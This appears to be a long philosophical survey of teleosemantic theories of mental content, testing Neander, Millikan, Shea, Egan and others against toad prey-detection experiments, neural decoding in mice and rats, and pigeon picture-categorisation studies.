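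The second clause is Neander's solution to the distal content problem, which Dretske raised with his example of bacteria. A worm-shaped patch of light on the retina also causes the T5(2) cells to fire, and selection favoured that response. But selection favoured it because it enabled toads to respond to worm-shaped things, not the other way round. Unlike Dretske's solution, the clause doesn't depend on learning, so it works for a toad that has never caught anything.

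### Room for error

On this theory, when Ewert's healthy toads turned towards a strip that moved like a worm, their T5(2) cells represented it correctly, because the strip was a small, elongated thing moving along its longest axis. The frog's signal is likewise correct when a pellet sets it off. But a toad with a damaged thalamus is in error when it snaps at a hand, as the damaged frog was.

Critics worry that Neander's theory leaves too little room for error. It would be odd if animals needed brain damage to make mistakes, but the theory does not seem to require that. If a contrast illusion or strange lighting produces a person's state for red when nothing red is there, the state misrepresents, even if the person's visual system is healthy.

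One of Ewert's findings suggests that, on Neander's theory, a healthy toad can also misrepresent its prey. Toads snap at the front end of a black worm crossing a white background, but when the colors are switched, they aim at the back end and usually snap behind it. The T5(2) cells show the same reversal, so the mistake arises before the tongue moves. The contents Neander assigns include a location, and here the toad seems to represent the worm as a little behind where it is.

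*Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) discusses the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which is distasteful to toads but activates their T5(2) cells and makes them strike. We would naturally say that the toad mistook the worm for something good to eat. Neander would have to locate that mistake outside the toad's visual representation, or deny that the toad made one. This limitation seems tolerable because her theory covers only perception.

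### Hidden causes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga both question whether the second clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea that a state represents whatever selection shaped the system to respond to. One possible reason for doubt is that light on the retina meets this condition as well as a worm does, but the second clause rejects the light for a different reason, which is that responding to it was only a means. Responding to worm-shaped things was also only a means of getting food. Neander can answer that the first clause has already ruled out food, because food value doesn't cause the response.

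Schulte, who thinks the two clauses are consistent, found a case where this answer fails. Garson retells it with an imaginary insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolve to catch only the red ones. The potassium causes the redness, which causes the toad's cells to fire, so the cells do respond to potassium. They also respond to redness as a means of responding to potassium. Both clauses therefore give the content "potassium-rich thing", although Neander wanted perception to represent visible features, not hidden ones.

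Schulte argues that smell may provide real cases of this kind. Real toads might provide another. Being a worm plausibly causes an animal to be long and thin and to crawl lengthwise. If so, T5(2) cells respond to worms by responding to worm-like things, and Neander's definition gives them the content "worm" after all. She would deny that the cells are sensitive to what kind of animal something is, since a cardboard strip sets them off equally well. But the same objection would apply to the potassium-seeking toad, because red paint would set off its cells too.

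Schulte keeps Neander's first clause and replaces the second with three conditions. The first requires the representation to come from a mechanism with perceptual constancy, such as the tiger has for the size of a deer. Toads also have size constancy. A 2.5-millimetre square covers about 2° of the visual field at 7 centimetres and about 1° at 14. In freely moving toads, retinal cells respond to this angle, but tectal cells respond to the square's actual size, within limits. So no single retinal pattern is the normal cause of the tectal cells' firing.

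A long list of retinal patterns could still be the normal cause, so Schulte's second condition is that the content is the most natural cause, by which he means the least disjunctive one. The insect's redness and its potassium both remain candidates. The third condition selects the more immediate cause, redness.

Garson calls the naturalness condition ad hoc because, although it gives the right answer, nothing else in the theory explains why contents should not be disjunctive. He prefers Dretske's appeal to animals that can keep learning new cues, which needs no extra principle because some animals do have that ability. Garson also argues that the potassium case has nothing to do with distal content, since everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect and the question is only which property it ascribes to the insect. This classification seems right, but Neander's theory needs to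 explain both what the state is about and which property it ascribes. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte defends his account against Garson.

It is unclear whether Dretske's solution applies to toads. Hand-feeding shows that they can form associations, but they seem to become less selective in general rather than learn a new way of recognising worms. Schulte's account fits toads better. The main weakness in the evidence is that toads paralysed with drugs lose size constancy, and their tectal cells respond to visual angle. Schulte can reply that a drugged toad is a poor guide to how the system works when it is performing its function, which is what matters.

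### Causes and correlations

Neander holds that a state can represent a property only if that property helps cause the state. Todd Ganson objects that visual systems can estimate distance from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. Suppose most distant things in an animal's surroundings are blue, for reasons unrelated to their distance. The animal's visual system could evolve to use blueness as a sign that something is far away. The object's distance would not have caused the response, so on Neander's theory the animal couldn't represent distance in this way, even though its behaviour depends on distance.

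This objection probably doesn't apply to the toad. Ewert lists the toad's cues to distance as motion parallax (nearer things shift more across the eye), triangulation and the focusing of the lens, all of which depend causally on distance. A related objection from E. J. Green is a bigger problem in the toad's case. Green argues that Neander's causal requirement, as she states it, turns the content "something moves from here to there" into "something is here, then something is there". A worm and an anti-worm differ only in how they move, so a theory that can't account for contents about movement would have trouble with Neander's main example.

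Collier drops the causal requirement. On his probabilistic version of the theory, a state represents C if it has the function of covarying with C, whether or not C causes it. A barometer carries information about a coming storm in this sense, though the storm doesn't move the needle. T5(2) firing has the function of covarying with both worm-like things and prey, so Collier gives it both contents. "Worm-like" explains how the visual circuit works, and "prey" explains why the toad strikes.

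Collier denies that this makes the content indeterminate, because each content serves a separate explanation. But the probabilistic version may allow more than two contents. T5(2) firing raises the probability of uninfected prey as well as of prey, and it was uninfected prey that fed the toad's ancestors. To exclude "uninfected", Collier needs some reason to think that selection favoured covariation with prey in general. Neander's causal requirement already excludes it. Ganson's cases are a good argument for loosening that requirement, but a theory that abandons it needs another way to limit the number of contents.

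### Testing Millikan against frog vision

In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte argues against the view that the frog's visual state represents "frog food". The argument, like a similar one Neander made in 2006, relies on the principle from mainstream vision science that a visual system represents a thing's surface features before anything deeper, such as whether the thing is useful. A theory on which the frog represents only food leaves out that first stage, which is what the experiments study.

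Ewert calls the T5(2) cells "prey-selective" and says that their output measures the probability that something fits the category of prey. He defines that category by which objects toads try to catch in behavioural tests, so a strip of cardboard can fit it perfectly. Since "prey" here does not mean food, his use of the word isn't evidence for either side, although it sounds closer to Millikan's view.

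Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, thinks that Neander's discussion of the toad should end the debate among teleosemanticists in favour of "worm-like", but that teleosemantics gains nothing from the result. Neuroscientists have to find out which cells matter and what makes them fire before anyone can work out what selection favoured the cells for, and by then the neuroscientists have explained how the toad recognises prey. On Egan's view, calling the firing a representation is just a convenient way of describing what the cells respond to.

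Egan is right about the order of discovery, since nothing in the 1978 experiments depended on the toad's ancestry. But a list of everything that makes the cells fire would include a hand, which sets them off in a lesioned toad. Researchers need some standard of normal working to treat that firing as a failure. Egan would take the standard from the mathematical function the cells normally compute, and a physiologist might take it from what typical toads do. The lesion experiments show that the science needs such a standard, but not that the standard has to come from natural selection.

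The result of Schulte's test also depends on which explanation the content has to fit. "Worm-like" clearly fits better in an explanation of how the toad's eye and tectum sort moving things, but an explanation of why toads have a system that sorts them this way has to mention food. Allen suggests that different theories of content may suit different explanations and need not compete. If so, Millikan and Neander could both be right, as long as neither claims that hers is the only correct content.

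If they do compete, evidence about learning could favour one of them. If a toad learned to ignore a dummy while its T5(2) cells kept firing at it as strongly as before, that would support "worm-like", because a later stage of processing would then determine what the toad tried to catch. If a toad that had tasted red earthworms stopped striking at them, and its T5(2) cells stopped responding to them too, that would help Millikan, though Neander could say that the cells now represented worm-like things of other colours. Neander's reply would be less convincing if smell and taste also came to control the same cells, because the things that activated them might then have little in common except being good to eat.

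## What an experimenter can read from a neuron and what the brain uses

Ewert's group recorded from toads' nerve cells one at a time. Neuroscientists can now record from thousands of cells at once and use a computer to infer from the firing what the animal was looking at. They call this decoding, and often suggest that it reveals what the brain represents.

### Rebuilding a film from a mouse's brain

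*Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* describes an especially successful attempt. Mice watched greyscale film clips while a microscope recorded about 8,000 cells in each animal's primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process input from the eyes. The researchers rebuilt fifty ten-second clips from the activity of five mice. The rebuilt clips had a pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.57 with the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Earlier work with still pictures had reached 0.24, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

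The researchers trained a neural network to predict each cell's activity from a film, using about an hour of film and recordings per mouse. To rebuild a clip the network had never processed, they started with a blank grey film and used the network to predict how the cells would respond to it. They compared this prediction with the cells' recorded activity, changed every pixel slightly to reduce the difference, and repeated this a thousand times. Seven versions of the network each produced a film, and averaging these films improved the match by 28%.

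Nothing like this happens in the mouse. The researchers could train the network only because they had the films as well as the activity each film produced. A mouse can't compare its V1 activity with the film, because it has no access to the film except through its senses. The researchers also gave the network the mouse's running speed and the position and width of its pupil, which affect how V1 responds. The mouse's brain may have its own signals about running, but it has no camera recording of its eye. Each version of the network also needed roughly an hour for ten seconds of film, and the mouse's brain certainly doesn't take that long.

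The rebuilt film may not show what the mouse saw. The procedure searches for the film that best predicts the recorded activity, and the rebuilt film predicts it better than the real one does. Where the two films differ, the network may have modelled the cells wrongly, or the cells' activity may have departed from what was on the screen. The researchers say their data can't distinguish these possibilities.

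An animal may also make little use of information that its neurons carry. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 cells in the visual cortex of mice looking at tilted patterns. Single cells were unreliable, but a weighted sum of about 20,000 of them could distinguish 45° from 46° on 95% of test trials. The smallest decodable difference was about 0.35°. In another laboratory's behavioural tests, mice could only tell apart angles that differed by about 29°, some 80 times more. Stringer and colleagues concluded that later stages of processing limit what mice can discriminate, but added that mice may still use the fine detail for something else.

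Decoding also doesn't show which part of the brain an animal relies on. *Data-driven ANN-based visual decoding enables unsupervised functional alignment* trained decoders on six brain areas, one at a time. Four of the areas were each enough to reconstruct the video almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.997. The animal might have been using all four areas to see the video, or only one.

### Showing that an animal uses a signal

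One improvement is to include the animal's choices in the analysis. *MINT*, a set of tools for analysing neural recordings, includes a measure called intersection information, the part of the information in a group of cells that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. Its developers applied it to the auditory cortex of mice that were telling tones apart. Cells that distinguish the tones but whose activity is unrelated to the mouse's choice score low. A high score is still only a correlation, because another part of the brain could be driving both the cells and the choice.

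*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) proposes four criteria for saying that neural activity represents something. The activity must correlate with that thing and help cause behaviour. Removing the activity must block the behaviour. The activity must also have a purpose that determines when it misrepresents.

Recording is enough to test the first criterion, but testing the second and third requires intervention. Ewert's stimulation and lesion experiments on toads provided evidence of both kinds. The most convincing intervention would replace one signal with another. If researchers could make a mouse's V1 respond to a left-leaning pattern as it normally responds to a right-leaning one, and the mouse then reported a right-leaning pattern, it would be hard to deny that the mouse was using that activity. Silencing cells is less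 informative, because a mouse that can no longer do the task may simply be blind or drowsy.

The third criterion seems too strict. If four areas carry the same information, an animal might use all four and still manage if it lost any one of them, just as an aeroplane may use two engines but be able to fly on one. Even a perfect intervention wouldn't show what a signal means. If stimulating a toad's tectum makes it snap when no prey is present, the signal could mean "food" or "worm-like thing".

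### Brette's objection to neural coding

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks the phrase "neural coding" causes confusion. An experimenter who controls what an animal sees, and finds that a cell's firing varies with it, can use the firing as a code because she knows both the stimulus and the response. The animal has only the activity of its brain. In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) defends this view against more than two dozen published commentaries. One example in the debate is the heart, whose cells fire faster when an animal runs. An observer could estimate running speed from them, but hardly anyone would say that the heart encodes running speed. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, objected that this isn't a reasonable coding analysis. Brette replied that we still need to explain what makes a coding analysis reasonable.

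Brette also argues that codes lead to a regress. A code needs a reader who knows what its symbols stand for. If the reader is another part of the brain, a theory of representation still has to explain how that part knows what the firing stands for. Brette doesn't reject representation altogether, but he thinks the arguments for it concern whole persons and don't show that individual neurons' firing encodes anything.

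Some commentators conceded that researchers pay too much attention to what they themselves can decode, and proposed asking what the brain could decode. Brette answers that only the experimenter literally decodes anything, since the brain doesn't turn its activity back into angles of tilt. He is right about the word, but the proposal can be restated without it and without imagining a reader inside the mouse's head. One can ask whether later cells respond differently when V1 responds to 45° than when it responds to 46°. If they never do, the difference in V1's response is of no use to the mouse.

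Garson defended the coding metaphor on historical grounds. In the early twentieth century, Edgar Adrian showed that sensory nerves fire faster when the stimulus is stronger, and Garson doubts that Adrian could have framed the question without the idea of a code. Brette replies that people study how air pressure relates to rain without mentioning codes. This answers part of Garson's argument, but Garson also thought that the metaphor let Adrian ask what the firing was for, which nobody asks about air pressure. Brette agrees that biology has to explain purposeful behaviour but denies that it needs codes to do so. Barack and Jaegle object more generally that Brette mischaracterises the causal claims behind coding. They regard coding as a legitimate way to analyse a complex system into parts.

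*Modest and immodest neural codes* (Cao and Rathkopf, 2019) is the reply to Brette closest to teleosemantics. Cao and Rathkopf think his arguments succeed against "immodest" codes, which neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study, but not against "modest" codes, which neurons may learn. They expect modest codes to explain only a limited amount.

Teleosemantics also has an answer to the regress. A beaver needn't know what a tail slap stands for, provided that diving in response to one helped its ancestors. All a consumer needs is a suitable response. But this answer doesn't address Brette's complaint about decoding, because an experimenter's success in reading a cell doesn't show that the cell has a consumer. Brette has since extended his criticism to information, representation, computation and prediction in his new book, *The Brain, In Theory*, the subject of an interview introduced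 in *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* (Middlebrooks, 2026).

### Whether a neuron can receive a meaningful signal

Before that exchange, Rosa Cao had argued that signals have meaning only if their receiver can use them to gain rewards from its environment and has some flexibility in how it responds to them. A vervet monkey that hears a leopard alarm meets both conditions, since it can save its life by climbing a tree and can respond in more than one way.

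A single neuron is a poor receiver by comparison. It takes in chemical signals from other neurons and fires or stays silent, and any reward that follows goes to the animal. Cao concluded that signalling between single neurons has meaning only in a weak sense, at best. Neurons' firing may carry much correlational information about the outside world, but they have little or no access to meaningful information about it. Genuine representation of the world requires the whole organism as its receiver, and any particular set of neurons contributes only a little to that.

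Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, gives two reasons for a similar conclusion. The first is that most neurons don't divide, so they form no lineages for natural selection to act on and therefore have no evolutionary interests of their own. Bacteria do have such interests. Some release a signalling molecule when enough of their own kind are nearby, and their neighbours respond by forming a protective film, which benefits them. The second reason, which Rathkopf regards as more fundamental, is that behaviour usually comes from many neurons acting together, so one neuron's firing rarely leads to anything we could recognise as serving the animal's interests.

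The objection that neurons don't have offspring seems weak, because hearts don't either, and they have functions. Neurons and groups of neurons could get functions in the same way, and a part with a function can be a consumer in Millikan's sense. If a receiver itself had to benefit, the muscles that move a frog's tongue couldn't be part of one.

The point about small contributions has better support. When the researchers in the film study removed half of the 8,000 cells from the analysis, the match with the original films fell by only 10%, so no single cell can have mattered much. But a single pair of nerve cells steers the cricket away from bats, so some neurons do contribute a lot. Cao could accept this case by saying that the receiver is still the cricket, or a large part of it. Her view would then allow one neuron's firing to represent a bat, as long as it signals to something that can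 act on it. She still has good grounds to deny that the next neuron along the path, taken alone, receives a message about bats.

Another worry is that nobody can say where the receiver begins and ends. In a network of neurons, the same firing might count as the sending of a signal, the signal itself or the response to an earlier one. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, replies that neuroscientists regularly settle such questions. On one theory of how people recognise faces, a region called the occipital face area detects a face and passes its output to the fusiform face area, which identifies whose face it is. A rival theory reverses the order. The two theories in effect disagree about which region is the sender. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which is evidence against the first theory.

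### Place cells and Shea's theory

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, avoids the search for a receiver by starting from what the whole system achieves. He limits his theory to the kind of representation found in unconscious processing, and leaves aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. He first identifies task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by their contribution to the organism's own survival. A rat that learns to find food in an enclosure has such a function, because it reaches the food from several starting points and the reward keeps it doing so. On Shea's theory learning is enough, so the rat need not have evolved to search that enclosure.

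An inner state then gets its content from whichever of its relations to the world explains how the system achieves such outcomes. One of Shea's main cases is place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Suppose one fires when the rat is in the north-east corner of its enclosure. Its firing also correlates with the sight of a lamp near that corner, the smell of the floor there, and having walked two metres from the door. An experimenter could decode any of these from the cell.

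To choose among a cell's correlations, Shea proposes an evidential test, which asks how the system's success would change if one correlation became weaker or stronger while the others stayed the same. If the experimenter moved the lamp, the rat would still find its way as long as the cell went on firing in the corner, but it would go wrong if the cell followed the lamp. The correlation with the corner therefore explains the rat's success directly, while the correlation with the lamp had helped only by keeping the cell's firing tied to the corner. By this test the cell represents the corner, which gives an answer to the distal content problem.

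Food is a harder case if there is always some in the corner. If the experimenter moves it, the cell's correlation with food weakens and the rat does worse, so "food here" seems to pass the test too. The best reply is that the rat uses the same cell when it is looking for water or heading for its nest, and only the correlation with the corner explains its success at all three. If a rat had only ever used its place cells to find that food, the test might not distinguish between the two contents.

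Correlation with the rat's current location can't fully explain what place cells represent, because the cells also fire when the rat is somewhere else. While a rat rests or pauses, cells for neighbouring places may fire in the order the rat would pass through those places. It would be odd to say that each firing misrepresents where the rat is. Shea proposes that the rat uses these sequences to plan, and that their content then depends on how the cells relate to one another. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, so a sequence of cells corresponds to a route. If one sequence reaches the goal in four steps and another in nine, the rat could use the difference to pick the shorter route.

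Such correspondences are easy to find. Ten cells can be paired with ten places in more than 3.6 million ways, and under any of these pairings some relation among the cells will match the layout of the places. Shea therefore requires that the system use the relation. The tendency of one cell to activate another qualifies, because it affects what the rat's brain does next. The relations between honeybee dances probably don't qualify. They match the relations between places, but a follower responds to one dance at a time and never has to compare two.

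Recordings alone can't show whether rats plan with these sequences, just as recordings from V1 can't show what a mouse sees. The sequences might accompany a decision that the rat makes in some other way. A better test is to disrupt the sequences while the rat pauses, leave its place cells firing normally as it walks, and see whether it chooses worse routes.

### Theories of the strongest link

Some philosophers and psychologists think that information can determine what a state represents without appeal to success. Chris Eliasmith holds that a neural response represents whichever of its causes has the highest statistical dependence with it under all stimulus conditions. For Marius Usher, a state represents dogs if dogs are more likely to produce it than anything else is, and if it raises the probability of a dog more than any other state does. The second condition explains why a state that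 responds to all mammals doesn't represent dogs, even if dogs often set it off. Artiga and Sebastián acknowledge that these theories may capture how neuroscientists reason, since they often take a cell to represent whatever stimulus drives it most strongly.

Identifying what a neuron represents by its strongest statistical link can give the wrong answer. The fly-detecting cell fired 90 times with a fly present and 90 times without one. Suppose that a speck of dirt was present on all of those last 90 occasions and no others. Information theorists measure dependence in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The cell carries 0.21 bits about whether a fly is present, 0.26 about whether a speck is, and 0.62 about whether either is. The strongest link is with "fly or speck", or with "speck" if a theory excludes disjunctions. Usher's first comparison also favours specks,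 because the cell fired at all of them but missed ten flies.

Robert Rupert, who defends a related theory for natural kinds, seems willing to accept results like this. He considers females that choose mates using an inner state that correlates better with males of another species than with males of their own, and suggests that the state may represent those other males. Artiga and Sebastián object, as they did about the predator and the droneflies, that this would make it hard to explain the females' behaviour or why they have the mechanism.

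Strongest-link theories have three further problems. A neural state's strongest link is usually with something close to the senses, such as the pattern of light on the retina, so these theories tend to give the wrong answer to the distal content problem. They also can't easily allow two states to have the same content, because only one state can be the best indicator of a thing. This is a problem if the brain has backup representations, as the decoding of one video from four separate areas suggests it might. Finally, the theories don't explain what makes something a representation, since heart cells also have a strongest link to something.

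The amount of information a neuron carries may not even be independent of its function. According to Rathkopf, a classic review reports that one of the frog's auditory neurons carries 133 bits per second with a coding efficiency of 90%, meaning that 90% of the variation in its firing carries information about the sound. To get figures like these, researchers have to test a neuron with the kind of stimulus it is best suited to process, and choosing that stimulus already involves a judgement about what the neuron does for the animal.

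### Egan's view of content as a gloss

Egan's doubts about the toad extend to all of these theories, which look for something that she thinks cognitive science doesn't need. In her view, the explanatory core of a computational theory is the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Part of a rat's brain might add up distances and directions, for example, and would compute the same sum if someone connected it to something other than legs. When neuroscientists say that the result represents the rat's location, they add what Egan calls a gloss. They choose the gloss because it usefully connects the mathematics to their original question of how the rat finds its way home. Egan thinks no further fact about the brain makes it the one true content.

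This fits much of scientific practice. The team that reconstructed the films had good reason to describe V1 activity in terms of pixels. Someone studying how mice avoid predators would describe it differently, and the two descriptions could both be correct. This also explains why neuroscience has made so much progress without an agreed theory of content.

Some glosses are better than others for reasons that have to do with the animal. "The rat is in the corner" explains why the rat sets off in the right direction. Moving the lamp would show that "the lamp is in view" doesn't. Shea takes this as evidence that content is real. He argues that purely neural explanations would leave out why a pattern of activity leads to behaviour that suits the rat's surroundings. Egan can agree that facts about the rat limit which glosses are useful, but insist that they do so only once someone has decided which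 of the rat's abilities to explain.

Their disagreement is clearest in cases of error. If a place cell fires in the wrong corner and the rat misses its food, Shea holds that the rat's brain has misrepresented where it is, whether or not anyone is studying it. Egan would say that the mechanism may have computed its function correctly from misleading input, and that the firing is an error only relative to the task the neuroscientist is trying to explain.

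## What trained pigeons can tell apart

Philosophers have to reconstruct the history that gives a frog's or toad's prey detector its function, because there is no record of what the animal's ancestors ate. With a trained animal, the experimenter decides which responses to reward with food and can record every one. Pigeons suit this work because they see well and will sort pictures for grain, including pictures of things they did not evolve to recognise.

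### Trees, water and one woman

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck when a photograph had people in it. In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable tested 11 birds on three more categories. Four birds had to pick out slides showing any part of a tree, three had to pick out slides showing water, and four had to pick out slides showing one particular woman, whom a photographer had followed on and off for about a year.

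A daily session consisted of 80 colour slides in random order, about half of them positive, meaning that they showed the target. Each slide stayed up for 30 seconds on average. During a positive slide, pecking brought food at irregular intervals that also averaged 30 seconds, so one slide might bring food up to three times or not at all. Pecking at a negative slide brought no food, and the slide couldn't end until the bird had gone ten seconds without pecking. A bird could tell from the first food that a slide was positive, so the researchers counted only the pecks before it.

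The slides showed trees near and far, in every season, and sometimes half hidden. The slides of water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to an obscure puddle, and many of the slides without water showed something blue, smooth or shiny. The woman appeared indoors and outdoors, from the front and from behind, alone and with other people.

After about 75 sessions, the birds had ten sessions made up entirely of slides they had never seen, 800 for each category. The researchers estimated how likely a bird was to peck faster at a randomly chosen positive slide (one that showed the category) than at a randomly chosen negative one. Scores could range from 0.5 for a bird that couldn't tell them apart to 1 for a perfect one. The averages were 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. The birds did as well on these new slides as in training sessions that mixed old and new ones.

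The pigeons erred more often by pecking at negative slides than by ignoring positive ones. At least three of the four birds in the tree group correctly ignored a picture of celery and one of a vine on a cement wall. Most of the birds looking for the woman ignored a picture of her husband wearing her scarf, but at least three of them pecked at a picture of her child. When the researchers chose new slides that they themselves found hard, the accuracy of nine of the 11 birds fell nearly to chance.

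*The neuroscience of perceptual categorization in pigeons*, a review by Güntürkün, Koenen and colleagues (2018), describes pigeons that learned to sort 128 photographs into 16 categories at once, and others that could distinguish malignant from benign breast tissue. Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita trained pigeons to peck at paintings by Monet and not Picasso, or the reverse, and the birds could then sort paintings they hadn't seen before. In *Pigeon neural responses during categorization of Monet and Picasso paintings* (Anderson, Parra and colleagues, 2020), 12 birds learned a smaller version of this task, with seven black-and-white pictures by each artist. Every bird eventually made at least 85% of its pecks at the rewarded artist's pictures on two consecutive days.

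### What the birds might be learning

Herrnstein and colleagues (1976) suggested that pigeons recognise trees by clusters of features, such as green on the leaves and wood in the branching parts, with no feature either necessary or sufficient. They rejected the simplest account, that a bird learns to look for one feature, because the birds didn't need a tree to be green, leafy or upright, and celery is green and leafy without being a tree. They also thought that inborn tendencies must limit which clusters a bird will try. These tendencies would have to be quite general, since no pigeon could have inherited a category for one woman living in Cambridge around 1970.

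Pigeons can still rely heavily on single features, including ones the experimenter never intended. Güntürkün and colleagues describe a study by Greene in which pigeons that seemed to be sorting pictures by whether they contained people were using differences in the backgrounds. Aust and Huber tested for this by pasting new human figures onto slides that the birds had learned to ignore. The birds pecked at these slides, so something about the figures must have mattered, though it may have been something small. In another experiment, pigeons sorting faces into happy and neutral relied mainly on the mouth, as people did.

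On a similarity account, the bird forms something like an average tree and compares each new slide with it. Herrnstein's group doubted that the slides had any useful average, because the trees in them looked so different. A bird might instead remember individual slides and treat a new one like the old ones it most resembles. Pigeons are good at memorising pictures, but memorising each one separately can't fully explain how they sort them. Koenen, Pusch and colleagues (2016) note in *Categories in the Pigeon Brain* that pigeons learn real categories, such as cats or flowers, faster than arbitrary groups of pictures. If the birds only memorised separate pictures, both kinds of group should be equally hard to learn.

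Soto and Wasserman's "common elements" model combines parts of all these accounts. Each picture activates many elements, some unique to it and others shared with pictures in the same category. Unlike the feature in the single-feature account, a shared element need not occur in every picture in the category. Each element has a link to a response, and the link changes after every trial in proportion to the error in the bird's prediction of reward. An element shared by many tree slides gains strength repeatedly, while one unique to a single slide gains strength only when that slide appears. The model therefore predicts that pigeons will transfer what they learned to new pictures, and that they will also learn to respond to a background that happens to go with reward.

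### How far association goes

Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, tested how much a very simple model of this kind could explain. They used data from 24 pigeons that had learned to sort striped discs into two categories. The discs differed only in the width and tilt of their stripes, so each can be plotted as a point on a graph with width on one axis and tilt on the other.

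The model covers the map with 400 points and gives each point a strength of association, *P*, with each category. After a trial, every strength changes by

α × (*f* − *P*) × *K*,

where *f* is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other, α is the learning rate, and *K* falls from 1 towards 0 with distance from the disc just shown. Suppose that α is 0.5 and all strengths start at 0. After one trial, the strength for the correct category is 0.5 at the disc's own position and 0.2 at a point where *K* is 0.4. A second trial with the same disc raises these to 0.75 and 0.36. To choose, the model adds up the strengths for each category, counting nearby points more, and responds in proportion to the totals. Only two numbers, the learning rate and how steeply *K* falls, vary from bird to bird.

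In one task, some birds could sort the discs by a single dimension, such as stripe width, while others had to combine width and tilt. People learn the single-dimension version much faster, presumably because they find the rule. The pigeons learned both versions in about the same time, averaging 4.25 and 4.5 sessions. The experimenters then moved the boundary between the categories. Accuracy stayed high for discs that kept their old category, began near chance for discs from a new part of the map, and began well below chance for discs whose category had changed. The pigeons relearned the map region by region, as did the model, whereas a bird that had discovered a new rule about width should have improved everywhere at once.

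The birds also learned categories that formed two concentric rings on the map, and even rings cut into alternating sections, for which a rule would be almost impossible to find. After training on the concentric rings, they did better on new discs outside the outer ring or inside the inner one than on discs from the rings. The model reproduces this too, because those discs lie further from the other category and so activate fewer of the wrong associations.

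The model produces a lot of behaviour from just two numbers. Turner and Wasserman acknowledge that they tried only one associative model and that pigeons might use other strategies in other conditions. The comparison of learning speeds involved just eight birds, so it could have missed a modest difference. A bigger limitation for explaining how pigeons recognise trees is that the model is given the two relevant dimensions at the start. It shows that association can draw a complicated boundary within those dimensions, but not how a pigeon looking at photographs extracts the dimensions in the first place.

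### Pictures and things

Weisman and Spetch warn in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects* that sorting pictures accurately does not show that a pigeon sees them as pictures of things. A bird might sort slides of trees as flat patterns of colour and texture without connecting them with trees. When pigeons learned to pick out photographs with fish in them, Herrnstein and de Villiers wondered how long ago the birds' ancestors had last met a fish. Weisman and Spetch object that nobody had shown that the birds connected the photographs with fish.

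Photographs and screens are designed for human eyes, which have three types of cone cell for colour. Birds have at least four and can see ultraviolet light, so a photograph that looks faithful to a person probably has the wrong colours for a pigeon. Biologists have misjudged what birds see by relying on human intuition. One study of 139 bird species whose sexes look alike to people found that in over 90% of them the sexes would look different to a bird.

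If pigeons do worse when an experimenter scrambles a picture, that is weaker evidence than it seems that they had recognised the object in it. Scrambling also makes them worse at sorting line drawings of watering cans and desk lamps, objects they had presumably never come across.

A better method is to train a bird on objects and test it on photographs of them, or the other way round. Spetch and Friedman did both, using two objects of the same colour and similar size but different shape. After the switch, some birds still got food for the same object, while for others the rewarded object changed. The first group did better in both directions, even when the objects were shown from angles not seen in training. Accuracy still fell at the switch, so the birds evidently noticed a difference.

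Aust and Huber tested in another way whether pigeons connect photographs with real life. They trained pigeons to pick out people in photographs with the heads missing, then showed the birds the heads. The birds responded more to the heads than to shapeless patches of human skin. In a later experiment, birds that had grown up without seeing human heads showed no such preference. This difference is hard to explain by anything in the photographs, because only the birds' experience of people differed.

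Birds also respond to videos without any training. Male pigeons court silent films of females, though a single feature might be enough to trigger this, just as a red patch on cardboard makes a herring gull chick peck. But female Japanese quail that watched a video of a familiar male mating later spent more time near the live male. A video of a different male mating didn't have this effect, so the females must have matched the male on the screen to the one they knew.

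Other attempts were less successful. Pigeons that had learned to tell the two ends of a room apart in photographs could do it in the real room, but pigeons trained in the room couldn't do it with photographs. Only one pigeon in six learned to distinguish photographs of two individual pigeons, although pigeons readily distinguish live ones. So pigeons can connect pictures with things, but success in one experiment doesn't guarantee success in another. In the 1976 experiment, the birds had never met the woman in the slides, so they can't have recognised her from life.

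### Recordings from pigeons' brains

Signals from a pigeon's eye pass through the midbrain to the entopallium, a visual area in the forebrain, and from there to higher visual areas. These higher areas group pictures to some extent even when a bird has no reason to sort them. Koenen and colleagues recorded from 33 cells in one such area while three pigeons looked at coloured shapes and striped patterns. The birds only had to peck at every picture. Two shapes, or two striped patterns, produced more similar firing across the cells than a shape and a striped pattern did. The firing showed no smaller groups within these two, such as one for red shapes. The researchers accept that visual similarity could explain the result, and it probably does, since a red circle looks very different from grey stripes.

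In *Emerging category representation in the visual forebrain hierarchy of pigeons (Columba livia)*, Azizi, Pusch and colleagues showed pigeons 96 photographs, again without requiring the birds to sort them. Using the activity of 36 cells in the mesopallium ventrolaterale, a higher visual area, a simple classifier could tell animate from inanimate things about 69% of the time. With 35 cells in the entopallium, it was right 62% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The information lay in the pattern across cells, so no single cell needed to respond more strongly to animate things. The result disappeared without the pictures of people. The researchers suggest that this is because laboratory pigeons have so much experience of people.

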